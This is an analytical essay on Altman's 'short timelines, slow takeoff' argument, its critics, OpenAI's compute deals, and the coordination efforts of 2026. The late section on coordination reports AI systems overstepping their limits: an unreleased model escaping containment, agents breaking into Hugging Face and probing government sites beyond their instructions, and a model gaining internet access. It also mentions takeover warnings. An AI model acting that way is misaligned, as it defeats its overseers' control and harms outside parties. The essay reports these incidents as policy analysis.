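Altman predicted a slow takeoff as well as recommending one. In spring 2023 he told The New York Times that it would be a "very slow takeoff". Daniel Kokotajlo, who was then testing models for dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, disagreed. When a LessWrong reader asked him about Altman's remark, he replied that a lot of people at OpenAI were mistaken and that he hoped they would change their minds. He had previously given about even odds of AGI by 2030, but now expected AGI slightly sooner and a faster takeoff. He had not discussed this with OpenAI's leaders and could not say exactly how far he and Altman differed. He suggested that people test their views on an interactive model of takeoff speeds built by the researcher Tom Davidson. He thought that people who found almost no settings that produced the takeoff they expected should offer others a different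 model.

Altman later moved toward Kokotajlo's view. In a Reddit Q&A in early 2025, he called a fast takeoff "more plausible than I thought a couple of years ago", according to Maginative's *Key Takeaways from OpenAI's Reddit AMA*. That June, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he described using AI tools to build better AI as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", meaning an early form of AI that improves itself.

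In February 2026 Altman went further, saying in an interview, "It's going to be a faster takeoff than I originally thought", and calling this stressful. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* quotes the interview, which took place in New Delhi alongside an international AI summit, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026). Altman also called AGI "pretty close" and said the technology OpenAI used internally was speeding up its research.

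Altman is unusually well placed to judge because he sees unreleased models, but he also benefits when people believe that his company's products are about to become far more powerful. Still, his forecast fits poorly with his 2023 argument. If AGI is close and the takeoff will be faster than he expected, the world is moving from his safest quadrant toward short timelines with a fast takeoff. His explanation is also a problem for the argument, because it concerns AI that speeds up research, not a stock of idle chips. An early start was supposed to keep the takeoff slow by keeping hardware scarce, but by his own account research sped up anyway. A defender can reply that the takeoff would have been even faster if AGI had come later, though nobody can observe that alternative.

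According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman called on 30 November 2026 for limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, and the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows. He had already written in 2023 that developers might have to slow down together at critical points. By late 2026 he was relying much more on deliberate limits than on an early start.

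### Measures of pace

Measurements give some support to the view that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests of AI models into one scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index, which Bogaart and colleagues describe as above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

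A higher score does not translate simply into useful work. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's jobs, and none met the standard it expects of employees, including the two models at the top of the index. Claims about speed have a deeper problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does. If a point near the top of the index represents more or less improvement than a point near the bottom, a steeper line does not show that capability is rising faster.

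The share of AI research that AI performs is a closer measure of takeoff. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. This is a very rapid change, but the share doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If that 26 percent took no time and the rest went as before, research would go only about 35 percent faster. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the true gain could be larger.

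Direct estimates of the gain are still modest. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026, and then at about 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic. In August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but did not believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Outsiders have trouble checking such figures. METR, an evaluation group, had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about how to interpret it.

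### Has the takeoff begun?

Whether this counts as a slow takeoff depends on when it began. In *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (spring 2026), the interviewer suggested, half in jest, that the singularity had started on 1 January, and Altman replied that "it does feel like we are somehow in the takeoff". If it began then, it had lasted eleven months by December, which is too short to tell whether it is slow or fast. *Are short timelines actually bad?* says the takeoff had already begun by early 2023. If so, it has lasted nearly four years and is slow. Altman's own 2023 definition counts from the first AGI, and in February 2026 he still described AGI as close, which implies that it had not yet arrived.

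By Christiano's economic test, the slow stage has not started, because world output has not come near the 19 percent annual growth needed to double in four years. One participant in a later LessWrong discussion argued that anyone who expects AGI within a few years should expect a takeoff that Christiano would call fast, because the economy has had no time to change first. A rough calculation supports this. If world output grew by 3 percent in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by about 37 percent in each of the next two years to complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2028. If AGI set off explosive growth before then, the four-year doubling would almost certainly be incomplete, and the takeoff would be fast by this test.

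## OpenAI's part in shortening timelines

Other critics asked whether OpenAI behaved as though it believed Altman's argument. In March 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared Altman's essay to a statement that ExxonMobil might publish on climate change. The oil company consults leading environmentalists and promises to do everything they ask once climate change becomes a real threat. An environmentalist would be pleased, but would wonder why the company was still pumping oil and whether anyone would recognize when the threat had become real. Alexander thought Altman's promises were very good but raised the same objection, since Altman did not apologize for OpenAI's past work on more capable AI or plan to stop it.

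The obvious objection to the climate comparison is that every bit of warming does harm, while AI does little until it reaches some dangerous level. On this view, GPT-3 hurt nobody, so OpenAI could build chatbots now and become careful later. Alexander answered that harmless chatbots still "burn timeline", meaning they use up the years alignment researchers have left. In 2022 the forecasting site Metaculus put superintelligence at around 2043. By the time he wrote, its forecast was 2031, which cut the expected remaining time from twenty years to eight.

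He called that shift something of an over-update. The forecast is also a poor measure of OpenAI's influence, because forecasters would also predict earlier dates if they simply learned that AGI was easier to build than they had thought.

Altman had defended OpenAI's releases as a way to let society adjust gradually. Alexander pointed out that a company that wanted this would release an AI system, wait until society had fully adapted and researchers had learned all they could from it, then release the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and was planning to announce GPT-4 within months. Nobody thought society had adapted to any of them. OpenAI was gradual only in the sense that it did not build up years of secret research and release it all at once.

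### Three arguments on OpenAI's behalf

Alexander had not asked OpenAI for its reasoning, but he had heard enough debates to guess at three longer arguments behind the essay.

One argument is about the race between developers. If the careful developers are two years ahead of the careless ones, they can use that lead once, by slowing down until the others catch up. If they slow down now, alignment researchers get two more years to study how to stop chatbots from using offensive language. If they slow down just before dangerous AI arrives, researchers get two more years to study systems that might design superweapons, which is far more useful. On this argument, the careful developers should go at full speed until then.

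The compute argument extends Altman's worry about overhang from hardware to algorithms. The aim is to lengthen the time between an AI somewhat smarter than people (an IQ of 200, in Alexander's example) and one with an IQ of 1,000. If people do a lot of AI research now, they will find most of the easy improvements themselves, and further progress will have to wait for bigger computers. If they do little, the weaker AI could find those improvements and reach an IQ of 1,000 on existing hardware before anyone notices.

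The fire alarm argument is that going faster now might leave more time between a warning shot, such as an AI killing a few people with a drone, and the truly dangerous systems. Governments and companies could respond usefully in five years, but perhaps not in five months.

All of these give up time now in the hope of getting some back later. Alexander thought the trade was good only if the time lost early really led to more time later, if a little late time was worth a lot of early time, and if everyone involved played their part without a mistake at the end. The first two conditions are *r* and *w* in Christiano's calculation, which has no term for the third.

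Alexander doubted that any of the three held. DeepMind had thought it was building a lead, but OpenAI caught up. OpenAI then thought the same, but at least Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of its own, and startups soon matched its image generator, DALL-E. He concluded that the research had moved everyone forward together. Alignment researchers told him that they already had enough work to do on existing systems. One said that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. The plan also relied on governments to respond sensibly to a crisis, and on companies to give up lucrative products later, even though they were racing in 2023.

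His doubt about leads has held up well. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of Epoch AI's index. OpenAI itself wrote in a 2026 cybersecurity plan that advanced capabilities "tend to diffuse quickly" and that leading American labs were unlikely to keep the most advanced cyber abilities to themselves for long. If a lead lasts only months, a company cannot build up two years of extra time to use at the critical moment.

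Still, Alexander welcomed the essay. He hoped OpenAI was moving "from safety laggard to safety model" and asked it to make its promises firmer. For example, OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to start helping that project. A typical condition for doing so is that the project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Alexander wanted to know who would judge the odds and decide which projects qualified.

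### ChatGPT and the delay of GPT-4

One LessWrong commenter on Altman's essay was open to the idea that short timelines help coordination, but only if the people shortening them are trying to coordinate. The commenter thought OpenAI had both shortened timelines and made coordination worse by releasing ChatGPT, which greatly intensified the race. OpenAI had done some useful things for coordination, in the commenter's view, but not nearly enough to make up for this. The profit motive made the commenter more suspicious, and they would not have been surprised if the argument was an after-the-fact justification for what Altman already wanted to do.

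This suspicion doesn't refute the argument, which could be correct whatever Altman's motives were. The suspicion was also hard to test in early 2023, because the argument and OpenAI's commercial interests were both reasons to go fast.

OpenAI's own *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published less than three weeks after Altman's essay, contains some evidence on the other side. It names "acceleration risk" as a concern and as one reason OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before the launch. OpenAI also hired forecasters with good track records to predict how different ways of releasing GPT-4 would affect the race. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the model more quietly than GPT-3 would each reduce acceleration.

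OpenAI did not wait the extra six months and gave no reason for that decision. It did explain why quiet publicity might not help much, since recent releases had shown that new and easily accessible abilities attract attention anyway. Readers could not tell how much of the six months it did wait was meant to avoid a race and how much the testing would have needed in any case.

The delay shows some restraint, but it is hard to reconcile with the quadrant claim. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* lists "accelerated AI timelines" among the effects of racing that increase the risks of AI to society, yet Altman had just called short timelines part of the safest quadrant. The report lists declining safety standards separately, so it treats shorter timelines as a harm in their own right. This weakens the possible defence that OpenAI objected only to timelines shortened by a reckless race. Another LessWrong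 commenter noted that a company that delays a product to avoid acceleration does not seem to be pursuing short timelines.

CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, used the release of large language models as a case study in "costly signals", statements or actions that the sender can't back down from without some loss. Its report found that researchers responded well to OpenAI's published risk assessment of GPT-4, but that the assessment, overshadowed by the release of ChatGPT four months earlier, did less to convince a wider audience that OpenAI was committed to safety.

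### The dispute over chips

In February 2024 OpenAI's interests began to conflict with Altman's argument. The Wall Street Journal reported that he was talking to investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, about raising up to $7 trillion to make AI chips. That was 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023, according to *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* (Daniel, 2024). OpenAI wanted more chips, but by Altman's own reasoning a shortage of computing power would keep the takeoff slow.

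The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out the contradiction at once. Lovely predicted that Altman would not raise the full sum, but calculated that even 1 percent of it would nearly double annual spending on chip-making equipment. More chips would make AI more capable without improving anyone's understanding of it, and would add to the overhang that Altman had said he wanted to avoid. Lovely wanted Altman to say so if he had changed his mind about overhangs. Alexander had the impression that OpenAI was sincerely interested in safety, but only as far as safety was compatible with scaling up AI as fast as possible.

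In a public reply that Daniel quotes, Altman told critics of the plan that they could help secure the future or "write Substacks about why we are going [to] fail". The reply did not address the overhang. The following month, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he denied ever saying "We're raising $7 trillion" and said that his post joking about eight trillion was a response to misinformation. But he also called compute "the currency of the future" and said he wanted heavy investment to make much more of it. Less than six minutes later, he repeated that short timelines with a slow takeoff are the safest quadrant, and admitted to feeling pressure from an arms race. He did not try to reconcile his call for more compute with his case for a slow takeoff.

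A LessWrong commenter who worked on AI chips argued on Altman's behalf that an overhang is dangerous because so much idle hardware comes into use at once. The commenter said that chips that go straight into AI data centers instead raise capability step by step, and developers get immediate feedback on any failures. The commenter added that specialized chips suit particular kinds of models, so they might not be able to run a superintelligence with a very different design.

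An opponent replied that people should compare a world with Altman's chip plan to one without it, not steady use of chips to a sudden release of idle ones. Even factories built for specialized chips, the opponent argued, would leave the world with more hardware able to run a dangerous new algorithm. The opponent compared this to someone who wants fewer red cars on the road but builds 100 car factories because blue cars are selling well.

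Timing is also a problem for Altman's argument. The commenter who worked on chips assumed that money invested in 2024 would take about five years to produce new chips. If AGI also arrived around 2029, the new factories would relieve the shortage just when it would have to slow progress for the argument to hold.

Another participant defended the plan by arguing that the first AGI would be less dangerous in a world already full of weaker AI. If AI agents already protect everyone's money and computers, and researchers already use AI to explore biology and nanotechnology, a new AGI would have fewer easy ways to gain power. This is a reasonable case for using weaker AI widely, which requires chips. But the same chips could later run the AGI, so the benefit depends on whether the defenses improve faster than the systems they have to stop.

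The same participant, who later conceded part of the argument about overhangs, thought that the $7 trillion was largely an aspiration and that any part of it that did happen would have happened anyway. They would have preferred half the money to go to research on controllable AI. Altman's plan matters less if they are right, but it is still inconsistent with his argument.

Some readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Lovely's article also appeared, thought Altman did not need the overhang argument, because he might simply believe that faster AI is good for people alive today and worth some risk. That would explain his conduct without assuming that he deceived himself, but it would also mean that his case for speed never depended on a slow takeoff.

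### The computing deals of 2025

Apart from the chip plan, OpenAI found another way to get computing power on a huge scale. By November 2025, it had taken on more than $1 trillion in financial obligations for AI infrastructure, including data centers with Oracle and SoftBank and chips from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Fortune (2025). Lovely, also writing in 2025, put the total at up to $1.5 trillion.

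Most of this was promised spending, and OpenAI did not have the money. The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts* bases the lower figure on more than 20 gigawatts of capacity, about the output of 20 nuclear reactors, at some $50 billion per gigawatt. An analyst quoted there said OpenAI was "in no position to make any of these commitments". Some suppliers were helping to fund OpenAI's purchases from them. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which committed to filling the resulting data centers with Nvidia's chips, and critics called the arrangement "circular", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Nvidia Fuel $1 Trillion AI Market With Circular Deals* (2025) reports.

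The deals are consistent with chips going into use as they are made. Fortune reports that under a contract with Amazon, OpenAI was to start using computing power immediately and have all of the planned capacity by the end of 2026. To the extent that OpenAI rented hardware that already existed, it was using up an overhang. Hadshar and Lintz thought a leading developer might do this on purpose. But orders this large also give suppliers a reason to expand, and more supply reduces the shortage that Altman's premise depends on.

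### Did coordination get easier?

Altman's other reason for wanting AGI soon was that short timelines seemed "more amenable to coordination". Hadshar and Lintz had thought the early years favorable because the leading companies were few, all Western, and mostly concerned about risk. By late 2026 those conditions had weakened. More developers were at or near the frontier, including Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which did not exist when Altman published his essay. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, came from China and were only some months behind the strongest American ones. An American slowdown longer than that gap would risk losing the lead unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

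In July 2026, more than three years after Altman wrote that coordination would be important at critical junctures, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to control the pace of progress across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

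OpenAI did slow down on its own several times that summer and autumn. In early August it said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under its own safety framework, it slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

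*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that by 18 August OpenAI had also paused frontier training, after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* justifies strengthening the company's safeguards by citing the Astra findings and an incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

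Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI announced the September pause within hours of disclosing that agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. Condon counts this as the company's second halt in three months and dates the first to July, after the Hugging Face attack became public. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company dated the pause from 20 September to 1 October and attributed it to a research model that had gained limited internet access.

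OpenAI lost time by pausing, so these pauses are better evidence of restraint than anything Altman wrote in 2023. But no other developer had agreed to pause too, and the September pause lasted less than two weeks.

The companies came closest to acting together on 12 September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Within nine hours that day, the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). They agreed on a goal, but their proposals depended on collaboration and to some extent on regulation, and competition, profit and President Trump's opposition stood in the way, according to Huamani and Chan (2026) in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.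 Four days after the endorsements, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026) reported disagreement within the industry over a coordinated slowdown.

Events in 2026 resemble Alexander's fire alarm. AI agents did alarming things, and within weeks rival executives were calling for restraint. That supports the idea that visible danger makes coordination easier. It gives less support to Altman's premise, because the companies moved closer in response to the behavior of powerful systems, which could have the same effect in any decade. By 2026, the number of developers and the strength of Chinese models had made an agreement harder to reach than it would have been in 2023.

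In September, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about the dangers of AI and coordinate efforts to keep it safe, Condon reports. The US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026). The channel could help in a crisis, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI. Trump told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and intended to stay there.
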